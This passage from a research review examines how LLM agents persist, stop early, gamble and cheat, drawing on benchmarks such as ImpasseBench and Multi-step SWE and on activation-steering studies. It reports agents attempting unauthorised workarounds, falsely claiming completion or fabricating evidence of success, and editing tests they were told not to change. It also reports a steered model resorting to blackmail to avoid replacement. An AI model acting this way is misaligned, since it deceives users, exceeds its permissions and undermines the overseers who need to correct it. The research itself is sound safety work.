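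By turn 100, models without a reasoning phase made more mistakes when errors made up a larger share of their history. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 showed this pattern, though they were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Sunk costs can't explain it, because the task has no failing project to continue or abandon. Context length doesn't explain it either, because the histories were equally long.

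Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning may protect a model from copying its mistakes when each step is simple, but it may help less in a search, where the agent must use earlier results to choose its next step. Xiao and Yu told their agents to think step by step, and most still switched less often after a dead end.

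*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the record's length and of failure separately in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 40% of attempts with no failed actions and in 7% of those where failed actions made up at least two-fifths of the record. Much of this gap may arise because harder tasks cause more failed actions.

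To isolate the effect of a record of failures, one study paused tasks partway through and inserted either failed actions or neutral turns of the same length, without changing the state of the household or the number of remaining actions. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, and three neutral turns lowered it by about 6. Across all versions, failed actions lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns did.

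Length therefore had a larger effect here than in Xiao and Yu's search task, where neutral steps affected only one model. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and a lower success rate does not show that the agent persisted with a failing approach.

Deleting two real failures from the record raised success by 14 to 20 points, although this also shortened the context. This is compatible with Gumaan's finding that deletion caused more repeated calls, because deletion did not significantly change how many tasks the model Gumaan tested completed. Gumaan also expects deletion to do less harm when the software picks words partly at random, since the model can then make a different choice from the same context.

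### Staying with a goal that has become worse

The agents in these studies lost nothing by abandoning a failed path, but in many real tasks an agent that changes course loses useful progress. An appendix to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, by Molinaro and colleagues, covers this case with a fishing game designed to study the sunk-cost fallacy in people. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish over 300 rounds and scores a point for each full net. Every round brings a new offer for each animal. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it.

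Suppose a net can hold 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs. The player can now get either 2 crabs or 8 fish per round. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crabs takes seven rounds and starting again with fish takes five, so the player should give up the crabs.

A model that looks ahead calculated how much better or worse it would be to abandon the current goal. A player's indifference point is the advantage of leaving at which they are equally likely to stay or leave. An ideal player's indifference point is zero. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative value means they leave too early.

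| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when leaving a worse goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

GPT-5 persisted more than people did and filled fewer nets. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched only 10 times in 40 games, and never more than once in a game.

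Gemini and Qwen came closest to the human indifference point, but that does not mean they play like people. Qwen was closer to the ideal than GPT-5 but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but the human data were public, so Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that it was trained on them.

Players can persist too long in this game for reasons other than sunk costs. The crabs in the net still count toward a point if the player continues, so they are not a sunk cost. A player may overvalue that progress, enjoy finishing what they started, or fail to calculate how quickly a better offer would fill a new net.

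The model may also have been copying its earlier choices, which were listed in each prompt. After 50 rounds of choosing crabs, "crab" is a likely next word whatever the offers are, which could explain Claude's near-total refusal to switch. To separate these explanations, researchers could start a model with 20 crabs already in the net, once with a record of the rounds that produced them and once without. The best choice would be the same in both versions, so any difference in the model's choices would have to come from the record.

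## When coding agents stop and when they carry on

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits programs. Like a player in the fishing game, it can stay with a goal too long, after success has become impossible, or give up too soon, while success is still possible. Software work offers the best evidence on both errors because automated tests can show whether the agent finished the task.

### The cost of each error

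Suppose a finished repair is worth $50 and using the rest of the budget would cost $10. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%, regardless of how much money has already been spent. An agent that continues at a 5% chance loses $7.50 on average, and one that quits at a 60% chance gives up an average gain of $20.

An agent rarely knows its chance of success, but it can often find out in a step or two. It can also ask for help, which may be the best choice if a person can easily remove the obstacle.

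A fair test needs both solvable and unsolvable tasks. An agent that gave up at the first error would get the best score if every task were impossible, and an agent that never gave up would look ideal if every task were solvable.

### Repairs that need outside help

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called ImpasseBench, in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault. Six, such as a read-only disk, require outside help. Three interfere with testing but still let the agent write a repair, and two disappear if the agent tries again. In the last, the reported bug is already gone.

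Eight models made 19,371 runs in total, with up to 80 steps per task. An agent could always stop by submitting its work and stating that the work was unverified.

For each fault, the researchers wrote rules for when an agent had seen enough to recognise the problem. With a missing software package, for example, the agent had to get an import error and also try and fail to install the package. With a lost connection, it had to see three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

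When the fault required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average, but they used all 80 steps in 33.5% of runs. The table covers only these faults. Its last two columns show results when agents also had a tool for asking a human.

| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence | Budget used up | Budget used up, with tool | Asked for help, with tool |
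|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 41% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22 | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Four of these models account for nearly all the exhausted budgets, so the average of 33.5% describes no single model well. Better coding ability doesn't guarantee that a model will stop in time. Haiku solved 60% of the tasks when they had no fault and Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43%, but Haiku was far more likely to run out of steps.

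In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a library for analysing database queries, but the source folder belonged to the administrator account. The agent's edit failed, and by step 13 in the detailed log (step 5 in the paper's introduction), it had enough evidence to show that it could not change the folder's permissions itself. It then made 67 more tool calls, including retrying the edit and changing a throwaway copy of the code, before stopping at step 80. In 3.8% of runs with faults like this one, agents also tried unauthorised workarounds, always after they had enough evidence to stop.

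Continuing past that point is not always a mistake, because an agent can sometimes write a correct repair without being able to run it. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder 30B never asked for help with a missing package and nobody restored it, yet the model's repairs passed the official tests in 46 of 100 tasks. The missing-package fault made up only about 6% of the runs in the table, so it hardly affects the overall figures.

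The experiment also did not penalize agents for taking more steps. An agent whose only goal is to finish the repair therefore has a reason to use every available step, like the agent in the earlier example that gambled because it had to reach 100.

### A way to ask for help

Calling the tool for asking a human ended the run and submitted a form describing the problem, what the agent had tried and the help it needed. Among pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% without it to 6.7% with it. The average number of calls after the agent had enough evidence fell from 39 to 17.5. Chen and colleagues added the tool together with instructions to use it for persistent problems, so either could have caused these drops.

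In the sqlparse task, the tool shortened the delay but did not remove it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 12 but asked for write access at step 43.

The tool changed little for the two Qwen3-Coder models, which almost never ran out of steps anyway. Qwen3-Coder 30B usually submitted its work as unverified, which is an honest way to stop but not a request for anyone to fix the problem.

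The tool also led to some premature requests for help. In one version of the test, the connection returned after two failures, but GPT-5.6 Terra asked for help in nine runs and Kimi K2.5 in one, and none of these ten runs submitted a repair. All ten were among the 24 runs by the two models in which the file editor failed first. In the other 14, the agent continued and always produced a repair, and eight of these repairs passed the tests.

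A request is most useful if the recipient can continue the work. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74% of the requests as containing enough information for that. Nearly all the others did not fully describe what the agent had already done and tested.

### A monitor that points out the evidence

Since Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the software around the model. When the monitor detected a pattern such as a denied edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change, it sent the model a list of these events, a question about what work was still possible, and a partly completed request form. The model could ignore these and continue.

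The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks, each with five different faults that required outside help. The model asked for help in 42.5% of runs with the monitor and 16.3% without it. After a request, a script removed the fault and the model continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the share of tasks it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

These successes depended on the script removing the fault, since the model solved none of the tasks before then. A real user would have to remove the fault themselves. The effect also varied by fault. The number of solved tasks rose from 2 to 43 out of 102 when the model could not write to the source folder, but fell from 32 to 26 when it lost its connection early, because the monitor gave no reminders about connection errors.

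Chen and colleagues tested the monitor only on Qwen3-Coder 30B, which already stopped well before its budget ran out. We therefore do not know whether the monitor would help Haiku or Kimi, the models that most often continued to the limit.

### Stopping early in longer projects

Agents made nearly the opposite error in a test of longer projects. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 stages. In one stage, the agent might have to upgrade a program to a new version of a language or make part of it faster. The agent had two to four hours per stage and built on its own code from earlier stages. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it passed every stage in only 18.5% of its runs.

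Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit. Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports, from passed and failed stages, to see why agents had stopped. The failed stages divided as follows:

| Final report | Share of failed stages |
|---|---|
| Stage complete, no shortcoming mentioned | 52% |
| Specific failures or missing features | 26% |
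| No final report | 19% |
| Time limit given as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents that named a failure and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. This is the clearest case of quitting early, although more time might not have led to success. Agents that reported completion made a different error, because they did not recognise that they had more to do.

An agent's report that it had completed a stage was weak evidence that the work was correct. When agents reported completion without mentioning a shortcoming, the stage failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all stages. These reports were more informative for some models than for others. Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the stages it reported this way and 43% of its stages overall, while Grok 4.7 failed 82% and 86%.

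Some of these mistakes are understandable because most of the final tests were hidden. In a project to build a web-page layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but miscalculated the size of certain elements. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. The scoring was also strict. In 88% of failed stages that asked for faster code, the code produced the correct output but was not faster than the reference solution.

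In other cases, the agent had seen a sign of the problem before it stopped. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, then stopped with more than three hours left.

False reports of completion are also common outside this benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that they made up 75.8% of failures on a set of personal-app tasks among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished. Requiring evidence before an agent stops can help. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), such a rule reduced unsupported stops from 40 to none in 66 runs that began with unfinished work. But preventing an early stop does not guarantee success. In a smaller test on new kinds of fault, agents correctly completed 31 of 36 runs with the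 rule and 30 of 36 without it.

### Why both errors occur

A habit of continuing while visible checks fail and stopping once they pass could produce both results. When an agent cannot edit a file, the original problem remains visible whatever the agent tries. In Multi-step SWE, agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed, even if hidden tests would have failed.

Agents also continue after they have succeeded, which fits this explanation because they still cannot see the hidden tests. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, tested every version of the code that agents produced while fixing bugs. For two open models on two sets of tasks, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct repair. Agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring. Across a wider group of models, agents broke a correct repair and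 failed to restore it in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached one. Some checking is reasonable, because an agent does not know which version is correct. In Multi-step SWE, passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same stage lasted about equally long, which also suggests that agents often could not tell whether they had succeeded.

This habit cannot explain the 26% of failed stages in which agents listed known problems and stopped. It also does not explain why the GPT-5.6 models usually stopped within a dozen calls when they faced a fault they could not fix. Models appear to differ in how readily they leave a task unfinished.

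The two benchmarks also measure effort differently. ImpasseBench allows 80 steps for a small repair, while Multi-step SWE allows hours for a large request. An agent that gave every task the same moderate effort could run out of steps on ImpasseBench and stop early on Multi-step SWE. No model appears in both studies, and the models in Multi-step SWE are mostly newer, so a change between generations could explain part of the contrast in results. Running the same models on both benchmarks would help settle this.

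Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found both errors in one set of 1,184 failed runs by older models. The researchers marked the point after which an agent never recovered from its mistake. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that point. In the others, the agent mostly did one of the following:

- ran checks that could not change the outcome (28%)
- tried to repair the wrong problem (24%)
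- repeated the same approach (15%)
- reported success with fabricated evidence (15%)

However, Zhao and colleagues identified the point past which the agent could not recover in hindsight. When they gave another model only the task requirements and the earlier part of each run, it recognised at most 29% of the cases in which the agent had already passed that point. An agent mid-task may have had equally little reason to give up.

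Mistaken optimism is another likely cause. *BAGEN* (2026) tracked models' predictions during tasks that they eventually failed. After using 60% of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible.

### Whether past effort plays a part

Neither main study varied past effort while keeping the agent's prospects the same, so neither shows a sunk-cost effect. In Multi-step SWE, for example, an agent at a later stage has done more work but may also be starting from worse code. Agents passed 70% of stages that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure.

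In ImpasseBench, agents had usually taken fewer than ten steps when they first had enough evidence to stop, so they had little past effort to protect, although this effort would have grown as they continued. The tool for asking a human also reduced persistence without changing how long agents took to gather the evidence. This suggests that the available ways to stop mattered more than past effort. But a person with a sunk-cost bias might also abandon a project more easily when offered an acceptable way out, so the result does not rule out one in the agents.

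Copying, one of the explanations for persistence discussed earlier, seems plausible for some models. After an early loss of connection, Kimi and Haiku both continued for about 70 calls, but 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's.

In Multi-step SWE, agents stopped despite hours of earlier work, whereas a simple sunk-cost effect would make them carry on. They may have overlooked defects because the code was their own, although agents can be just as uncritical of code that someone else wrote. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five agents continue from failed work that another agent had submitted as complete. On one set of tasks, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code.

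None of the agents in that study discarded the inherited code and started again. They had spent no effort on the code themselves, and it looked nearly finished, with the median version already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests, so their choice isn't clear evidence of reluctance to waste effort. A test of sunk costs has to keep the code the same and vary only the work that led to it.

### An experiment that would isolate past effort

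Researchers could save an unfinished repair at a point where an agent might reasonably continue or stop. One group of agents would reach that point after 10 steps and another after 60. The extra steps should reveal nothing about the repair. For example, the software could show the second group each file in many small pages. Before the agents decide, the software would restore the saved code for both groups and give them the same remaining budget.

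The second group would also have a longer context, which could affect its choice. A third group could therefore have the short history plus 50 steps from an unrelated task that drew on a different budget. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* provides a template for this neutral history and for testing whether it matters who did the earlier work.

The chance of success must also be close to the break-even point, which it was not in Bose's test. Researchers could estimate this chance by running many copies of the agent from the saved point until each finished or used up the budget. They would need a separate estimate for each history, because a longer context might itself make success less likely. They would then use only the repairs for which the chances were about equal across histories.

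With the values from the first example, continuing is worthwhile above a 20% chance of success. Researchers could choose some repairs with a 15% chance of success and others with 25%, and tell the agents the value of a finished repair and the cost of the remaining steps. If the group with more past work continued more often than both other groups, that would be evidence of a sunk-cost effect. This bias would cause mistakes at 15% but prevent some at 25%, where agents would more often err by quitting too soon.

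## Why these patterns arise: training and internal states

An experiment like this could show that an agent has a sunk-cost bias, but not where the bias came from. Training could plausibly contribute to the patterns in this report, because a model learns from human text, may practise mathematics, and earns rewards for correct answers and finished tasks. Other researchers have looked for internal states that change a model's choices, such as one that builds up as a task goes badly.

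### Human text and mathematical training

A language model first learns to predict human writing, which includes many stories about gamblers and failing projects. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting such writing requires some representation of emotion, because a desperate character makes different choices than a calm one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and the model may draw on the same knowledge when the assistant is in trouble.

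Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after this second stage. Its emotion-related directions were similarly active in both versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Much of this structure therefore seems to come from predicting text. Some patterns also seem to appear before chat training, as in the base model that already rated gains more strongly than losses.

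But we can't predict from imitation which human behaviour a model will reproduce, since human writing includes both people who chase losses and people who warn against it. Many models also weigh gains and losses about equally, and most show little sunk-cost effect in a single decision, so they don't simply inherit human biases. Imitation better explains why a role in the prompt, such as an executive loyal to a failing division, can change a model's choices.

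The best evidence on the effect of mathematical training is still Ge and colleagues' finding that mathematically trained variants of three open models made choices more in line with expected value. Such training can explain good choices between gambles with stated odds, but it is less clear that it helps when a model has to judge its own chance of success.

### Why a 5% guess can pay

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models make up facts partly because common tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers often use the same scoring in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else as a standard choice for reasoning models.

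Under this scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is not risk seeking here, because a wrong answer loses no points. It becomes a problem if a model learns to guess under these rules and then does the same where mistakes have serious consequences.

Scoring by accuracy can also make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that o4-mini is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it abstains more often.

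Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so guessing pays only above that level of confidence:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 5% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
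|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | −1.00 |

This gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about a similar rule.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues added such rules to the SimpleQA questions they gave to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

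Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that eleven frontier models showed almost no response to penalties for wrong answers. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and science, and the penalties went up to 100, where answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Reasoning models did no better than the others, so mathematical training apparently doesn't solve this problem.

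The two studies may disagree because of their prompts. Kalai and colleagues told the models the confidence threshold, while Mohamadi and colleagues stated the penalty and left the models to calculate the threshold. The questions also differed, and models may detect a missing obscure fact more easily than a mistake in their reasoning. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering difficult questions wrongly when the penalty far outweighed the reward.

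A model that often abstains may still not be weighing the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate had little room to rise, but without the instruction, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

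Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it, but their choices still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when given the probability, but hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

The best evidence that rewards cause this behaviour comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors and kept the other settings almost identical. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

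This shows that a reward can teach a model to guess or to abstain, but not that rewards explain the behaviour of every commercial model. A single model that was given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. It may therefore be easier to teach a model a general level of caution than to teach it to adjust to the stakes.

### From answers to actions

One of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks is SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs software and succeeds if its code passes the tests. Submitting a repair with a 5% chance of passing earns an expected score of 0.05, while honestly reporting that the agent is stuck earns zero. But if a bad repair would harm the user nine times as much as a good one would help, the agent should submit only when it is more than 90% confident that the repair is good.

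Pass-or-fail scoring puts an agent in a similar position to the earlier one that must reach 100. Agents trained this way could learn to take long shots, to continue while any chance remains, and to stop as soon as the visible tests pass. This fits the behavior of the agents that used all 80 steps on repairs they could not complete, and of those that reported success after passing only the public tests.

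This explanation doesn't fit the agents that listed known failures and stopped with an hour left, since continuing could only have raised their score. It also can't explain framing effects, because rewording a question doesn't change the score an answer receives.

An agent also has more choices than a model answering a question. It can run another test, ask for help, or take a step that it can later undo, and its mistakes range from trivial to disastrous. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") do not distinguish small errors from large ones. The experiments described above used questions and puzzles, so the extension to long tasks is plausible but untested.

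### Reading a state and testing its effect

A model's training shapes its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. To find a direction for some state, researchers can average the activations for texts with and without it and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average with the state − average without it

Researchers can then read the state in a new text by measuring how far the model's activations lie along that direction. A successful reading shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it, then check whether its choices change. They also need to try random directions of the same size, since any large enough disturbance can alter behaviour.

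### Paper losses and realised losses

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, show how the two tests can give different results. They studied the realisation effect, in which people take more risk while a loss is still open, such as when a share they own has fallen in price, and less once the loss is final. One explanation is that people keep their old reference point while a loss is open.

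Several models read stories about open and final outcomes and then chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The stories affected the bets, but the models bet more after larger final losses than after small ones, whereas people become more cautious. The main analysis compared open losses with breaking even, and final losses with a small final loss, so it did not compare open and final losses directly.

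In Gemma 3 4B, a direction in the model's activations built from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished open from final outcomes in new prompts. Bets were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase along this direction. But after Walsh and Barkett accounted for features of the prompts, such as their topic and the size of the outcome, this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

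Steering had no clear effect either. At every strength, adding or subtracting the direction raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero. If the direction controlled betting, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering may have been too weak to show whether the model's judgement of an outcome influences its bets. When they asked the model to label outcomes as open or final, similar steering only raised the share it labelled final from 14% to 20%. They also steered only one layer, and only at the last position in the text.

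### A direction that changes the size of bets

Lee and colleagues also failed to change bets by steering a single layer, but they succeeded by steering six layers at once in the two open models from their slot-machine study, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first showed that features of a model's activations partly predicted what share of its balance it would bet. These features explained about 17% of the variation for Gemma and 11% for Llama, after accounting for the balance and the round. But steering the models along the predictive direction did not change their bets.

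They then built another direction from the models' own choices. They averaged the activations in rounds where the bet was unusually large compared with other bets at a similar balance and stage of the game, and subtracted the average for rounds where it was unusually small. Adding this direction raised the bets more than adding random directions did. Removing it lowered the average bet, as a share of the balance, by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 for Llama.

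The comparison is not entirely fair. Lee and colleagues chose the six layers where steering changed the bets most, and the direction used for prediction came from a later layer and may mean something different in earlier ones. The result still shows that a direction can predict a choice without controlling it.

A direction built from the difference between large and small bets does not explain why a loss would lead to a larger bet. It should affect bet size if it affects anything, and it could do so as much after a win as after a loss. To study loss chasing, researchers could build a direction from the difference between rounds that followed a loss and otherwise identical rounds that followed a win, then check whether removing it eliminates the difference in bets.

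### Desperation in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotion words from stories Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters feeling each emotion. They used these directions to steer the model in seven coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" direction and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect.

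These two figures compare opposite extremes of steering, but one task also allows a comparison with ordinary behaviour. When the model had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast, it cheated 30% of the time without steering, always with a moderate amount of desperation added, and never with the same amount subtracted. The transcript the paper describes from a run with added desperation has no clear sign of emotion, so the text of a model's reasoning may not reveal such a state.

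They also tested a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Adding desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a generally unpleasant mood does not explain the effect.

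Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and stress that the term does not imply the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, examines that label and asks what it would take for such states to serve the same functions as human emotions, but the steering results do not depend on the answer.

### When a task is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state tied more closely to failure. They had three open models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the models were told not to use emotional words. The difference between the two sets of stories gave a direction they call "task badness". The reading along this direction rose when a message reported more failed tests, but not when it reported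 a longer running time.

They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests. The honest response was to report the contradiction. Changing the tests despite an instruction not to counted as cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations over the ten turns before cheating, but hardly rose in runs without cheating. After the model cheated, the reading fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, compared with 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing honestly.

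A rise in the reading within a run was more informative than any single reading. No particular level led to cheating, and in 73% of the runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

To test whether the state causes cheating, they subtracted several directions at the same strength on one task:

| Direction subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated |
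|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction had no effect, but subtracting a nostalgia direction lowered cheating by 14 points, so part of the larger drop may not be specific to failure. On a second task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

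Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the direction into a part that overlaps with 53 emotions and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, compared with 70% when they subtracted the remainder at the same strength. The emotional part had the stronger effect even though the stories avoided emotional words.

Steering that subtracted task badness made Qwen cheat less. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but in the runs without cheating it kept submitting honest repairs until it reached the limit. Other coding agents have shown the same fruitless persistence.

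At twice that strength, cheating fell to zero because the model no longer registered its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after receiving a message that the test had failed. This version would have scored best on a measure of cheating alone. Testing the steered model on a solvable task would not have revealed the problem, because it solved the solvable version of this task in all 20 runs.

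The other two models behaved differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so it could not predict cheating. Subtracting the direction still lowered cheating on a set of programming problems from 18.7% to 4%, but adding the direction did not increase cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, subtracting the direction lowered cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20%. It had no effect on a business assignment where the model could copy a competitor's work, possibly because the instructions did not clearly forbid copying.

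The steering that cut Qwen's cheating to 39% was also about ten times as strong as the natural rise before cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge that natural changes in this state probably account for only part of the cheating. The result is good evidence that the direction can influence cheating, but weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

### When a shortcut is also a gamble

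Cheating, which means breaking a rule or defeating the purpose of a task, differs from risk seeking. For example, a shortcut that is certain to pass the tests and go undiscovered is dishonest, but the agent takes no risk by using it.

It may still be a gamble for the user. In the list-summing task, Claude wrote a program that checked ten numbers and, if they were evenly spaced, used a formula that assumed the rest were too. The program passed the tests, but it would give a wrong total, without warning, for a list that broke the pattern elsewhere.

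A shortcut is a gamble for the agent when it might be discovered and penalized. Suppose an honest report of failure is worth 0, an undiscovered shortcut is worth 10, and a discovered one is worth −50. With a 5% chance of discovery, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 on average, so a risk-neutral agent that doesn't care about honesty would take it. With a 30% chance, it is worth −8 on average, and taking it would suggest that the agent is risk seeking or misjudged the odds.

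The blackmail scenario resembles gambling for resurrection. But steering raised the rate of blackmail without changing the situation, so incentives alone cannot explain the increase. Desperation might have made the model more willing to take risks, less concerned about harming someone, or more focused on avoiding replacement.

Researchers could separate these explanations by offering the steered model an honest gamble with the same odds and payoffs as a shortcut. If added desperation made the model accept both more often, that would suggest a change in its attitude to risk. If it made the model accept only the shortcut more often, the change would more likely be in its honesty.

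## Delegating consequential choices to an agent

An agent that takes a shortcut may be taking a risk with its user's results. This is plainer when an agent trades shares, because it decides what to do with the customer's money. In late May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents such as Claude and ChatGPT to its app. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers.

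Under the terms in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read all of a customer's account details but can trade only in a dedicated account. Customers can review each order or let the agent trade without approval, and they bear all the losses either way. Robinhood warns that the trading may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. One of its sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls by 2% or more in a day. An agent following that instruction would keep buying a falling stock even if it had no bias of its own.

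The case for delegating such decisions rests on three premises:

1. Models choose closer to expected value than people do.
2. Models are consistent.
3. Consistency serves the owner.

### How close models come to expected value

The evidence for the first premise is good for recent models and simple bets. Most people are risk-averse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a well-known experiment in which 56% to 81% of participants avoided risk, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. By contrast, five of the nine chat models that Marks and Vollberg tested took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower.

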